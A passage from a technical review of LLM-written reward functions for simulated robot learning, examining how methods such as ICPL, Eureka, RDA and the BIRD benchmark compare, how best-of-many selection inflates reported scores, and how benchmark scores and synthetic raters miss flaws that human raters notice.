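This comparison doesn't show how ICPL's rewards perform against hand-coded ones, because none of the published tables includes a policy trained directly on the reference reward. Eureka's wins over hand-coded rewards aren't a substitute, because Ma and colleagues used larger batches and retrained on each final reward. Yu and colleagues used the score from the search itself without retraining, so a lucky training run could count towards the result.

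The missing row would also help explain why the older methods did so badly. Their reward models learned from comparisons based on the reference reward, so a policy trained directly on that reward would be a natural upper limit. If that policy had also scored 0.3 on ShadowHand, the problem would be the learning algorithm or the length of training; if it had scored 10, the problem would be the learned reward models.

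### Were the older methods at a disadvantage?

The older methods started with far less information than ICPL. ICPL's LLM gets a description of the task and the environment's code, and was presumably trained on many reward functions. The older methods train a reward model from scratch, so it has to learn from the comparisons alone that, for example, speed matters. ICPL's advantage therefore comes partly from information the LLM had before the first comparison.

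The older methods also had to work with whole episodes, because Yu and colleagues wanted every method to compare full videos. B-Pref compares short clips of equal length, but episodes in these tasks vary in length. Yu and colleagues tried padding the episodes and cutting them into equal segments, but this didn't work well. Because of the varying lengths, they also left out the part of SURF that creates extra training examples by altering labelled clips.

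Finally, the synthetic raters used different scores. For ICPL, the rater used the sparse benchmark score, the same score used to grade the final policies. For the older methods, it used the total of the dense reference reward, which Yu and colleagues regard as a stronger and more informative signal. The dense reward does carry more information, but it can also favour different behaviour from the sparse score, as with the humanoid's bonus for staying upright.

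Yu and colleagues checked this by giving PrefPPO comparisons based on the sparse score. The results were mixed, though they describe PrefPPO's performance as similar. None of the results came close to ICPL's. With 15,000 comparisons, the humanoid's score rose from 1.317 to 1.867, while the quadcopter's fell from −0.250 to −1.322. The quadcopter had scored −1.288 with 49 sparse-score comparisons, so the extra labels didn't help it.

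One possible reason is that the program adds up scores over an episode. With the dense reward, it preferred the episode with the higher total. If it did the same with the quadcopter's sparse score, which is minus the distance from the target, it would have favoured short episodes. Hovering one unit away for 500 steps totals −500, while crashing after 50 steps at a distance of two units totals only −100. An oracle comparing these totals would prefer the crash every time, even if it read every score correctly.

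### How far the LLM gets without feedback

Open-loop sampling is a more informative comparison for ICPL than the older methods because it uses the same LLM and trains the same number of policies. It reached 78 percent of ICPL's score on Ant, 90 percent on Humanoid, 72 percent on ShadowHand and 95 percent on AllegroHand, and it equaled ICPL's score on FrankaCabinet.

Open-loop sampling also beat all the older methods at their largest budget on all seven tasks. Choosing the best of 30 videos takes 29 comparisons, so a person could in principle get these results with less effort than ICPL requires. Most of the apparent saving in human effort therefore comes from having an LLM write the rewards and keeping the best one, and the rest comes from feedback to the LLM.

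Yu and colleagues report that ICPL improved on open-loop sampling by an average of 27.4 percent across Quadcopter and the four running and hand tasks. The largest improvement was 52.4 percent on Quadcopter, where the average distance from the target fell from 0.041 to 0.0195. Both distances are much smaller than the best older method's 0.231. Without Quadcopter, the average improvement is 21 percent.

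### The best of 150 policies

Open-loop sampling does so well partly because of how Yu and colleagues calculate the scores. A run's score is the highest reached by any checkpoint of any policy in any of its rounds, and the table shows the best of five runs. Every ICPL and open-loop figure is therefore the highest score among 1,500 checkpoints, ten from each of 150 policies.

A maximum over many attempts can be high even if nothing improves from one attempt to the next. Suppose each attempt is an independent draw from a normal distribution. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for how far above the average, in standard deviations, the largest of $n$ draws can be expected to fall:

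$$\mathbb{E}[\max] \approx \big(0.2069\,\ln(\ln n) + 0.942\big)^4$$

It gives about 1.2 for 5 draws, 2.0 for 30 and 2.6 for 150.

Yu and colleagues give all the scores for one batch of six first-round humanoid rewards: 0.192, 0.593, 2.517, 2.744, 4.520 and 5.937. The batch comes from a trial with GPT-4o, a later model than the one in the synthetic experiments. The scores have an average of 2.75 and a standard deviation of 2.2. If the scores of 150 rewards were drawn from a normal distribution with that average and spread, the best would on average be about 2.75 + 2.65 × 2.2, or 8.6, which is close to the 8.306 that open-loop sampling scored. Six scores are too few for a precise estimate, and real scores needn't follow a normal distribution. Still, the example shows how a typical first attempt of under 3 can be consistent with a published figure of over 8.

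The calculation also matters for the comparison with the older methods. They train one policy per run, so their figures are the best of five policies, while ICPL's are the best of 150. ICPL's extra selection requires both human comparisons and computing time. On the humanoid, ICPL took 16.4 hours, while PrefPPO took 1.9 and PEBBLE 15.5 with 49 comparisons each. PrefPPO could have trained eight policies in the time ICPL needed. But on the hand tasks, the older methods scored below 0.35 in every run, and no plausible amount of extra selection would have closed the gap with ICPL.

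### The authors' reply, and the average run

Yu and colleagues acknowledge the issue in the 2026 version. They say the main figure deliberately shows the strongest candidate rather than an average run, and that ICPL's mean scores are also consistently better than those of the three older baseline methods. That answers the objection for those methods, but it doesn't show whether ICPL also beats open-loop sampling on average.

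The published standard deviations suggest that the best-of-five scores understate ICPL's advantage. Open-loop runs varied more, so taking the best of five raised the open-loop score further above its average. On Ant, the standard deviation was 2.34 for open-loop sampling and 1.69 for ICPL. Subtracting 1.17 standard deviations, the expected margin for the best of five, gives estimated averages of 6.6 for open-loop sampling and 10.1 for ICPL. By this estimate, an average open-loop run reached about two thirds of ICPL's average score, compared with 78 percent when the best runs are compared. The same calculation for ShadowHand gives 6.6 and 11.0.

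On Ant and ShadowHand, ICPL's average is higher than the open-loop average even without assuming a normal distribution. The largest of any five numbers lies between about 0.45 and 2 standard deviations above their average, so ICPL's average on Ant was at least 8.6 and the open-loop average was at most 8.3. On Humanoid and AllegroHand, the possible ranges of the two averages overlap.

Reporting the best run can also hide failures. On Anymal, where a robot dog has to follow changing commands, ICPL's best run had an error of 0.007, but the standard deviation across runs was 0.35. By the same arithmetic, the average error was at least 0.16, more than twenty times the figure in the table. A user who ran the search once could expect a much worse result than the published one.

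### Does the LLM learn from the picks?

Yu and colleagues also plotted the average score of each round's best reward on Ant and ShadowHand, and later rounds did better than the first. This is a more useful test than the final scores of whether the LLM used its feedback. If it had ignored the feedback, the best of six should have been about equally good in every round, however often someone picked a winner. But Yu and colleagues chose these two tasks because ICPL had gained most over open-loop sampling there, so the other tasks may not show the same pattern. In the 2024 version they described the improvement as monotonic on average, while in the 2026 version they claim only that scores improve after several rounds.

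Scores could rise over rounds even if the LLM never works out why one reward beat another. It would only need to copy the winner with small changes, as long as the rater keeps any change that helps. The prompt includes the bad example so that the LLM can reason from its contrast with the winner. Yu and colleagues tested the example's value by removing parts of the prompt. In the most reduced version, the LLM saw only the winning reward and the values of its terms.

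The version without the record of earlier winners, the descriptions of differences and the bad example scored 11.97 on Ant, almost the same as the full method's 12.04. It did slightly better than the full method on Quadcopter, ShadowHand and AllegroHand, and worse on Humanoid (8.214) and FrankaCabinet (0.513). Some of these differences are probably noise, since removing only the record lowered the Ant score to 10.50, more than removing all three parts did. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that the bad example usually helps, although picking it accounts for 20 of the 49 comparisons.

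Without those 20 comparisons, a run takes 29, the same number needed to pick the best open-loop reward. At equal human effort, the reduced version scored 11.97 on Ant, against 9.35 for open-loop sampling, and 13.66 on ShadowHand, against 9.48. It scored slightly lower than open-loop sampling on Humanoid and much lower on FrankaCabinet. Showing the LLM the winner seems to help on some tasks but not all.

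*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found a similar pattern with Eureka's method. The researchers generated 16 candidate reward functions for each of ten robot-arm tasks, either in a single round without feedback or over several rounds. The number of rounds made little difference on seven tasks. A single round did worst on the other three, which the search had not already solved: opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object.

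ICPL's results are harder to apply to current systems because the synthetic experiments used GPT-4-0613, a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. The 2026 paper reports the same ICPL scores as its earlier version. A stronger model might write such good first attempts that feedback adds little, as happened with some of the grid-world tasks in the previous section. It might also make better use of the feedback. Finding out which effect is larger would require a new comparison with open-loop sampling.

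### What an error-free rater can and cannot test

Yu and colleagues present the synthetic experiments as the easy case. If ICPL had failed with perfectly accurate picks, it would have been unlikely to work with people. It worked, and on Ant and ShadowHand it did better than open-loop sampling with the same number of policies. This is good evidence that ICPL can extract useful information from correct picks.

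But in these experiments, the LLM's instructions already described what the rater's score measured. For Ant, the instruction was to make the ant run forward as fast as possible, and the score was forward speed. The rater's picks could show which attempts had worked, but they added little information about the goal. A person may care about something the description leaves out, such as a steady gait. A synthetic rater could test whether the LLM learns such a preference from the picks if its score included one that the description didn't mention. None of the nine tasks was set up this way.

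A wrong score would also go unnoticed, because the same score grades the final policies. If people prefer a slower humanoid with a steadier gait, as Ma and colleagues' students did, a program that chooses by speed will still steer ICPL towards faster humanoids, and the table would show an improvement.

The program also makes no mistakes, however long it runs. It can rank two humanoids whose speeds differ by 1 percent as reliably as two whose speeds differ by half. A person with an independent 90 percent chance of judging each comparison correctly would get all 49 right in about one run in 175. Many of that person's mistakes might be harmless, such as choosing the second-best policy instead of the best, but this experiment can't show how many. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it also leaves out raters who can't rank two videos, or who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

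A person may sometimes be a better judge than the score. In FrankaCabinet, a policy earns a point only if the robot arm opens the cabinet far enough. If none of the six policies ever does this, they all score 0 and the program picks among them arbitrarily. Someone watching the videos could still see that one arm had reached the handle.

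## Comparisons at equal budgets, and what the scores miss

The experiments so far used different LLMs, learning algorithms and tasks, and trained different numbers of policies, so any of these differences could explain why one method scores higher than another. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* removes most of these differences with a shared test, the Benchmark for Iterative Reward Design (BIRD). In BIRD, each method is a group of settings in one program. Two methods that both keep the best candidate of each round therefore run the same code for that step, including the rule for breaking ties.

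### Forty policies per search

The researchers compared six published methods on 21 simulated robot tasks. Ten are Meta-World robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer, and five are MuJoCo tasks, such as hopping. Four come from Assistax, where a robot arm helps a person with things like eating or scratching an itch. The last two come from HumanoidBench, where a humanoid has to walk or crawl.

Besides Eureka, R\* and RF-Agent, the comparison includes REvolve, which keeps several separate populations of rewards and makes new ones by altering or combining the good ones. REvolve's developers had people rate the behaviour, but in this comparison it used the same hand-coded signal as the others. CARD writes one reward per round and skips training on any reward that fails to rank stored successes above stored failures. Only RDA, introduced in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee,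 Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), works without a score. It uses a vision-language model to rate video frames instead.

Each search trained 40 policies, eight in each of five rounds, except CARD's, which trained four. The researchers ran CARD only on Meta-World and MuJoCo. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards and acted as RDA's judge. Within each suite, all methods used the same learning algorithm and settings. The researchers ran each search ten times per task on Meta-World and MuJoCo and five times per task on the other two suites.

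Equal budgets required running some methods at a smaller scale. Eureka generated eight candidates per batch instead of 16, RF-Agent searched for five rounds instead of 11, and REvolve used three populations instead of 13. A method designed for longer or wider searches might do better at its original scale.

On Meta-World, the score-guided searches chose candidates by the environment's success signal, which is also the benchmark score. On the other 11 tasks, they chose the policy that earned the most reference reward, and the researchers then graded that policy by a separate benchmark score, such as forward speed.

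None of the compared methods trains its policies on the reference reward, so the study can show which search works best, but not how far LLM-written rewards are ahead of or behind hand-coded ones. Its scoring scales don't provide that comparison either. On MuJoCo, for example, 0 is the score of a policy that acts at random and 1 is the average score of the best method.

### Little difference between published methods

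REvolve did best of the six published methods on every suite except HumanoidBench, where RDA was ahead. Among the others, no method consistently beat another by more than the margin of error. CARD did worse than the rest, but the gap was smaller than the researchers expected, given that its search used a tenth of the training.

Later rounds added less and less. The researchers suggest this is because most of the rewards are weighted sums and the LLM's revisions mainly change the weights.

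They then tested 30 design choices by switching each one on in Eureka, RDA and CARD, wherever it applied. They ran nine tasks with five seeds each. To average across tasks with different units, they divided each change in benchmark score by the standard deviation of the unmodified methods on that task. Four choices clearly helped:

- evaluating each candidate at the point in training where its policy earned the most of that candidate's own reward, instead of at the end
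- giving the LLM a summary of the feedback
- choosing candidates by task success
- keeping the last four turns of the conversation in the prompt.

The other 26 showed no clear benefit, although some of them are central to published methods. One of these is reporting how each term of the reward changed during training. Eureka's original results were clearly worse without it, but Claude Opus 5 is a much stronger model than the GPT-4 used in those tests and may need less help.

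With only nine tasks, the experiment could easily have missed small benefits. One of the four successes may also be luck, because even if none of the 30 choices had any effect, about 0.75 of them, on average, would have a 95 percent interval entirely above zero.

### A search guided by a model's judgement

The researchers next combined simple choices into a new method. They started from RDA and tried 24 versions on four Meta-World tasks that the published methods hadn't mastered. The last version, ERA-U, had a success rate 21 percentage points higher than RDA's on those tasks, with a 95 percent interval of 11 to 32 points.

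ERA-U adds five things to RDA. The LLM writes down the idea behind each reward along with the code. The search evaluates each policy at the checkpoint that scores highest on the policy's own reward, which is the first of the four helpful choices above. The judge gives two ratings on a continuous scale, and it receives numerical information about the robot's state as well as images. A new reward replaces the current winner only if the judge rates its policy higher.

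ERA-S is the same method except that it chooses candidates by the success signal or the reference reward instead of the judge's rating. Comparing the two is the study's closest test of how much worse a search performs when a model's judgement replaces a hand-coded signal.

The researchers ranked the methods by comparing every run of one method with every run of another on the same task. The run with the higher benchmark score won, and they used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the wins into ratings. Across all 21 tasks, ERA-S came first and ERA-U second. The researchers report that ERA-U ranked above every published score-guided method except REvolve, so its lead over REvolve was presumably too small to be conclusive.

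This is good evidence that a search can work without a score while it runs. However, the researchers used benchmark scores to choose ERA-U's settings. The top two places stayed the same whether they left out the four tasks they had tuned on or all seven they had used during development, so the tuning doesn't explain the result.

The ratings depend only on how often a method wins, so one that always wins by 0.01 gets the same rating as one that always wins by 0.5. The ranking of the methods also varies by task. Every method got the maximum score for balancing a pole. On the other 20 tasks, ERA-S had the highest average on nine and ERA-U on three, the two tied on one, and a published method was ahead on seven.

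### Model judges compared with hand-coded rewards

The papers that introduced judge-guided searches did include hand-coded rewards. In RDA, GPT-5 first splits the instruction into subtasks, such as walking to a package and placing both hands on it. After training, it scores each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1 using frames from three attempts by each policy. The search keeps the reward whose policy has the highest average score, and GPT-5 revises that reward using its own notes on what went wrong.

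Lee and colleagues tested RDA on 12 tabletop tasks from the ManiSkill suite and four HumanoidBench tasks that involve handling objects. They measured the success rate and "alignment", which is how well the policy followed the instruction, as rated by GPT-4.1 from videos. Both run from 0 to 1.

| Reward | ManiSkill success | ManiSkill alignment | HumanoidBench success | HumanoidBench alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
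| RDA | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | slightly above 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Hand-coded, dense | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

In the package task, the humanoid is instructed to stand behind a package, stay in contact with it and push it to a target. An early RDA policy always moved the package to the target, but the humanoid leaned on it with its torso, and alignment was only 0.30. GPT-5 identified the weak hand contact and multiplied the reward for moving the package forward by the contact score of whichever hand was touching it less, so that pushing without both hands earned very little. Later rounds raised alignment to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka, whose humanoid threw the package, and 0.08 for the hand-coded reward.

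The hand-coded rewards were at a disadvantage in some ways. HumanoidBench has no written instructions, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own. The benchmark's reward doesn't include everything those instructions ask for, so its low alignment partly reflects a different aim. That wouldn't explain its low success rate, but this might be partly because RDA had more attempts. RDA could choose among 20 rewards on each ManiSkill task and 40 on each HumanoidBench task, while each task had only one hand-coded reward.

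RDA also isn't fully independent of the benchmark. Its prompt includes the code that defines success and an instruction to add a large bonus when the policy succeeds, so the rewards the judge chooses between contain the benchmark's own test. In one reward, for plugging in a charger, this bonus has a weight of 8, while all the other terms together can reach at most 6.8.

In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) set a harder target, GT Sophy, an AI driver that beats top human players at the racing game Gran Turismo. Experts had refined GT Sophy's reward over a long period. The new system received only a written goal, which was to win races while following the rules and showing good sportsmanship. In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten rewards and the system trained agents on five of them. GPT-4.1 described pairs of agents from video and driving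 data, and a language model used the descriptions to pick the better agent in each pair. The Bradley–Terry formula turned these picks into a ranking, and one of the researchers commented on the top-ranked agent.

The final agents trained for as long as GT Sophy and started last in races against 19 other cars. The researchers disqualified any agent that spent more time colliding or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. The table shows the results of ten runs of each version.

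| Version | Met the driving standard | Finished better than GT Sophy on average |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents per round, with human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One agent per round, with human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Five agents per round, comments by an LLM | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

An LLM-written reward can therefore beat a carefully designed one even when no score guides the search. But most runs fell short of GT Sophy, and all used one car on one track. When the search relied on the model's picks without human comments, seven of the ten final agents broke the driving standard.

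Ten people who knew the game also judged some of the pairs. The model agreed with them 74 percent of the time, and they agreed with each other 79 percent of the time. The model agreed with them 71 percent of the time when it had only driving data, and 63 percent when it had only video. Most of its apparent skill at judging races thus came from driving data that the human judges didn't have.

A third system uses preferences to test the reward code directly. *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) has a vision-language model compare short videos, then keeps the LLM-written reward that agrees with the most comparisons. This avoids training a policy on every candidate. In their example, a robot has to hammer in a nail. Choosing by task completion favours a reward based mostly on the nail's position, and the robot may then hit the nail with the handle.

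CoRe adds a learned reward model to the LLM-written code, so its results don't measure LLM-written rewards alone. Across ten manipulation tasks, agents learned faster with CoRe than with the environment's dense reward on some, such as hammering, and more slowly on others, such as opening a drawer.

### How to measure the distance between two rewards

If an LLM-written reward and a hand-coded one get similar scores, they might be nearly the same reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced the EPIC distance mentioned earlier, which tests this without training a policy. It ignores two differences that don't change which policy is best.

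One is scale, such as doubling every reward. The other is a bonus for progress that the agent has to pay back if it retreats. Suppose a robot hand starts 5 centimetres from a button and gains 1 point for each centimetre it moves closer and loses 1 for each centimetre it moves away. Every route to the button earns exactly 5 points, so the bonus doesn't favour one route over another. The general form of this bonus, called potential shaping, is

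$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after a step, $\Phi$ measures how promising a state is, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

EPIC first removes any such bonus. It replaces each reward $R$ with

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

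where $a$ is the action and the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. To see why this works, add a shaping bonus to $R$. The first term goes up by $\gamma\Phi(s')$. The second is the average reward for a step that starts from $s'$, and every such step now pays back $\Phi(s')$, so the term goes down by $\gamma\Phi(s')$ and the two changes cancel. The third term cancels $\Phi(s)$ in the same way, and the last removes any constant that remains.

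The next step is to calculate both adjusted rewards on the same sample of steps and find their correlation, which doesn't depend on their scale. The formula given earlier converts the correlation into a distance, which is 0 if the rewards are equivalent, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are exact opposites.

On Meta-World, Eureka's rewards were at a distance of about 0.2 from the reference rewards, compared with about 0.65 for random rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports about the same distance for RDA and CARD as for Eureka, and about 0.3 for the Gran Turismo method. On four MuJoCo tasks, the distances were 0.3 to 0.45 for the four methods and 0.74 for random rewards. The methods' rewards resembled the reference rewards less on these tasks, since a distance of 0.45 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6.

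Further rounds didn't bring the rewards closer on Meta-World. On MuJoCo, CARD's rewards moved closer by 0.10, Eureka's and RDA's moved away by 0.06 and 0.08, and those of the Gran Turismo method stayed level. The correlation between distance and benchmark score was near zero overall, but it reached 0.4 in one direction or the other on single tasks.

### Why closeness doesn't predict the score

EPIC ignores shaping, but shaping often makes a reward easier to learn from. Gleave and colleagues give two rewards for a small grid, one sparse and one dense, with an EPIC distance of zero. A learner with unlimited training would learn the same behaviour from either, but a real one may learn much more easily from the dense reward. Two LLM-written rewards can therefore be equally close to the reference and still produce very different policies.

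The measured distance between two rewards also depends on which steps are sampled. The distances in the BIRD study come from steps taken by competent policies, which Gleave and colleagues consider too narrow a sample. They built a reward called Mirage for a task in which a point must move around a wall to reach a target. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near a false target, where it is higher than at the real one. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.00005 on an expert's steps, because the expert never went near the false target, but 0.397 on a mixture of expert and random steps. Policies trained on Mirage averaged a return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for those trained on the true reward. The LLM's rewards may likewise resemble the reference reward in the states a skilled policy visits but differ from it in those a policy visits early in training.

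Distance can still predict results when the differences are large. In Gleave and colleagues' experiment, learned rewards at distances below 0.07 trained nearly expert policies, while those above 0.5 trained poor ones. The BIRD study compared only the winners of each round, most of them fairly close to the reference, so there was less variation for distance to explain.

Better measures than EPIC exist, but they wouldn't remove the main difficulty of telling which reward is easier to learn from. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) shows that a small EPIC distance between two rewards doesn't limit how much return can be lost, relative to the range of possible returns, by training on one when the other is the true reward. In thousands of small random environments, EPIC's correlation with this kind of loss was 0.778, compared with 0.856 for one of the paper's own measures. But that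 measure, like EPIC, gives zero distance to rewards that differ only by shaping, even when one is easier to learn from.

The racing experiments support the same conclusion with a simpler measure. Ma and colleagues compared each LLM-written reward with GT Sophy's reward and found that similarity had a correlation of only −0.177 with the agent's finishing place, where a lower place number is better. They also adjusted the weights of the rewards from two poor runs until they matched the best run's reward almost perfectly, then retrained the agents. One of the agents finished in a better place than before but collided more.

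### The same score under different rewards

Even an unlimited learner can behave identically under two rewards that disagree. Suppose an agent can reach one of three places, A, B or C. From best to worst, one reward ranks them A, B, C and another ranks them A, C, B. Under both, the agent goes to A and gets the same score. Its behavior differs only if something blocks the way to A, in which case the second reward leads it to C, which the first ranks last.

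Gleave and colleagues give a similar example with a cliff. One of their grid rewards penalizes walking along the top row and penalizes falling off a cliff at the bottom more heavily. Another favors a path along the middle row. If every move works as intended, the best route under both rewards is along the middle row. On a slippery grid, only the cliff reward makes the top row the better route. The distance between the two rewards is 0.27, well within the range for the LLM's rewards.

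Such matches are more likely because benchmark scores leave out much of what a policy does. On Meta-World, an attempt counts as a success if the environment's success signal comes on for even a single step, so a policy that slides an object smoothly to its target and one that knocks it there by accident are both counted as successful.

A high score shows that a reward worked for the learner and environment tested, but not that the LLM found the preferences behind the hand-coded reward, let alone the human preferences that the score was meant to represent.

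### What two raters saw

To check the scores against human judgement, two of the study's authors rated 257 video clips of trained policies from 22 tasks. They knew the study's purpose but not which method had produced each clip. They rated completion (whether the policy did the task) and naturalness (whether it did so the way they expected) on five-point scales. The table compares each clip's completion rating with its score, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

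| Suite | Clips | Average score | Average human rating | Rank correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 (0.60 to 0.89) |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 (0.38 to 0.72) |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 (0.00 to 0.76) |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.47) |

The two low correlations seem to have opposite causes. On Assistax, people's ratings were higher than the scores because people could see the arm reach the person and hold a sensible position, but often couldn't see whether the tool touched the right place. The score is probably more accurate there. On HumanoidBench, where the score in this table is based on the reference reward, people's ratings were lower because they could see that the humanoid wasn't really walking or crawling. Nine of the 67 HumanoidBench policies scored more than 75 percent of the mark for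 success, and the raters judged all nine unnatural.

The scripted hopping and rocking policies from the background section involved no training, yet they earned about as much reward as these strange gaits. The gaits are therefore due to a flaw in the reward function rather than an accident of the learning algorithm.

One policy for scratching an itch earned at least 75 percent of the reference reward but at one point pressed on the person's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The researchers note that this is enough to cause severe pain. The policy scored poorly on another hand-coded reward, which Assistax provides to represent human preferences. Human raters wouldn't necessarily have caught the problem, because someone watching a video might not have noticed the force.

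The two raters agreed less about naturalness than about completion, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.83 on the clips both had rated. The exception was HumanoidBench, where 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible, all given with high confidence. People seem to agree when a movement is badly wrong and differ over milder cases.

The study is too small to settle the order of the four suites. The raters had only 24 clips in common for completion and 17 for naturalness, HumanoidBench contributed only two tasks, and the interval for Assistax runs from no correlation to a strong one. The two raters also work on these benchmarks, so they may expect different things from a robot than most people would. However, the evidence that the walking reward is flawed doesn't depend on the ratings, because a backwards hop is clearly not a walk.

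The researchers also had Claude Opus 5 rate completion. Human ratings differed from the score by about 0.23 on average, whether the policy scored low, medium or high. The model's ratings were about as close for low and medium scores, but differed by about 0.42 for high ones. Some of this increase may reflect good judgment, since a judge that marked down a flailing walker would also differ from the score. But the human gap didn't grow similarly, so part of the increase is probably error. That error would hurt a judge-guided search most in its later rounds, when it has to distinguish good policies from very good ones.

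The model also rated clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome. The researchers rendered these clips again after people noticed the problem. Even then, the human raters marked 13 of their ratings as impossible to judge, which a judge that always returns a number cannot do.

### An oracle inherits its score's flaws

A synthetic rater has the opposite problem to a person watching a video, because it has exact access to what its score includes and no access to anything else. Suppose an oracle uses HumanoidBench's walking reward to compare a humanoid that hops backwards with a slower one that walks properly but earns less. The oracle picks the hopper, the LLM is told that the hopper's reward function was the good example and builds on it, and the next round may contain better hoppers. If the experimenter then grades the final policy by HumanoidBench's reward too, the result looks like successful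 learning from preferences.

Such an experiment couldn't expose the flaw, whatever its result. Adding random errors to the labels doesn't help, because the labels are still based on the same flawed score.

A simple model shows how much a search could overstate its progress. In this model, the score and human judgement are both normally distributed across candidates, with correlation $\rho$ between them. The highest-scoring of 40 candidates should be about 2.2 standard deviations above average on the score, by the previous section's formula for the largest of several draws. Its expected human rating is only $2.2\rho$ standard deviations above average. That is 1.7 with Meta-World's correlation of 0.78 and about 0.6 with HumanoidBench's 0.26, but an oracle experiment would report an improvement of 2.2 in both cases.

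These figures are rough, because the correlations come from two raters and inconsistent ratings would lower them. The model may also overestimate the results of strong searches, because it assumes that the relationship between score and judgement holds at the top of the range. On HumanoidBench, the raters judged all the highest-scoring policies unnatural.

An experimenter can catch some flaws by choosing candidates with one score and grading them with another, but the second score has to measure something the first leaves out. The BIRD study used separate scores for the two steps on its 11 tasks outside Meta-World. For HumanoidBench's walking task, the search used a reward that depends on forward speed and the final grade was forward speed itself, so a humanoid that hops along facing backwards does well on both.

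## Trials with human raters

Replacing the synthetic rater with people can improve a search in one respect and harm it in another, and the trials so far include examples of both. A person can see that a humanoid hopping backwards isn't walking, even if it earns a high reward, but may be unable to tell which of two running humanoids is faster.

### ICPL with volunteers

Yu and colleagues recruited seven students, aged 19 to 30, through posters on campus. None had worked with the tasks before. Five guided ICPL on Isaac Gym tasks, and the other two worked on a new jumping task that has no score.

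The volunteers did the synthetic rater's job. In each round they typed in the numbers of the best and worst videos, and at the end they chose a winner. They judged the videos without seeing any scores. Each new batch of videos took hours of training, so one experiment lasted two to three days.

Some tasks are easier to judge from video than others. With the quadcopter, volunteers could see whether it reached its position quickly and stayed there. With Ant and Humanoid, they had to estimate speed from how long each figure took to cover a distance, which is hard when figures run in different directions. With the two robot hands, they couldn't follow the exact angle between the object and its target. But a new target appears whenever the hand reaches the old one, so they could watch how often the target changed, which is close to what the benchmark score measures.

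Yu and colleagues left out four of their nine tasks. On three of them (balancing a pole, balancing a ball and opening a cabinet), the LLM could write a working reward without feedback. They left out the fourth, Anymal, because people couldn't tell from a video whether the robot dog was following its commands. Dropping it was sensible, but it means the results exclude the task where human choices would probably have helped least.

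| Task | Open-loop | ICPL, synthetic rater | ICPL, volunteers | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.0410 | −0.0195 | −0.0183 | 106% |
| Ant | 9.350 | 12.040 | 11.142 | 67% |
| Humanoid | 8.306 | 9.227 | 8.392 | 9% |
| ShadowHand | 9.476 | 13.231 | 10.740 | 34% |
| AllegroHand | 23.876 | 25.030 | 24.134 | 22% |

The last column shows the volunteers' gain over open-loop sampling as a percentage of the synthetic rater's gain. On Ant, for example, the volunteers gained 1.792 and the synthetic rater 2.690, which gives 67 percent.

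Yu and colleagues describe the human results as comparable to the synthetic ones or slightly lower, and as better than open-loop sampling on three of the five tasks. They give the average improvement over open-loop sampling as 18.4 percent, compared with 27.4 percent for the synthetic rater. (The five human improvements they list are 55.4, 19.2, 1.04, 13.3 and 1.08 percent, which average 18.0.)

This is mostly accurate for the raw scores, although the volunteers' ShadowHand score was 19 percent lower. But open-loop sampling would have achieved most of each score without any rater. On Humanoid and AllegroHand, the volunteers added little compared with the synthetic rater. The average also depends heavily on Quadcopter, where the volunteers' lead over the synthetic rater was only 0.0012 units of distance. Without that task, the average improvement is 8.7 percent for the volunteers and 21 percent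 for the synthetic rater.

### More than the rater changed

The trials with volunteers used GPT-4o, while the synthetic experiments, which also supplied the open-loop figures, used the older GPT-4-0613. If GPT-4o writes better rewards, the volunteers' scores would have been higher regardless of who made the choices. On Humanoid and AllegroHand, where the volunteers beat open-loop sampling by about 1 percent, the change of model could explain the whole difference.

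The scoring rule, by contrast, put the volunteers at a disadvantage. A synthetic or open-loop run gets the score of its best candidate out of 30. A volunteer's run counts only candidates the volunteer picked, so a good policy they overlooked doesn't help. In all three columns, Yu and colleagues then report the best of five runs by benchmark score, which wouldn't be possible for a task that really had no score.

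These runs don't show which of the two differences is larger. Repeating the synthetic and open-loop runs with GPT-4o would remove the first. Having volunteers also choose a winner from the 30 open-loop videos would remove the second.

The share of the gain that remained with volunteers also depends on how one summarises the five runs. As in the earlier section, the best of five should be about 1.17 standard deviations above the average, so subtracting that amount from the best run gives a rough estimate of the average run.

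| Task | Share of gain kept, best run | Share of gain kept, estimated average run |
|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 106% | 20% |
| Ant | 67% | 119% |
| Humanoid | 9% | 79% |
| ShadowHand | 34% | 69% |
| AllegroHand | 22% | 31% |

Quadcopter falls from first place to last, while Humanoid rises from last to second, behind Ant. On Humanoid, the volunteers' runs had a standard deviation of 0.53, compared with 1.63 for open-loop sampling, so their typical run was much better than the comparison of best runs suggests. The Quadcopter estimate is the least reliable, because errors can't go below zero and a few bad runs probably account for most of the spread. On Ant and ShadowHand, the finding that the volunteers' average was higher than the open-loop average doesn't depend on assuming a normal distribution.

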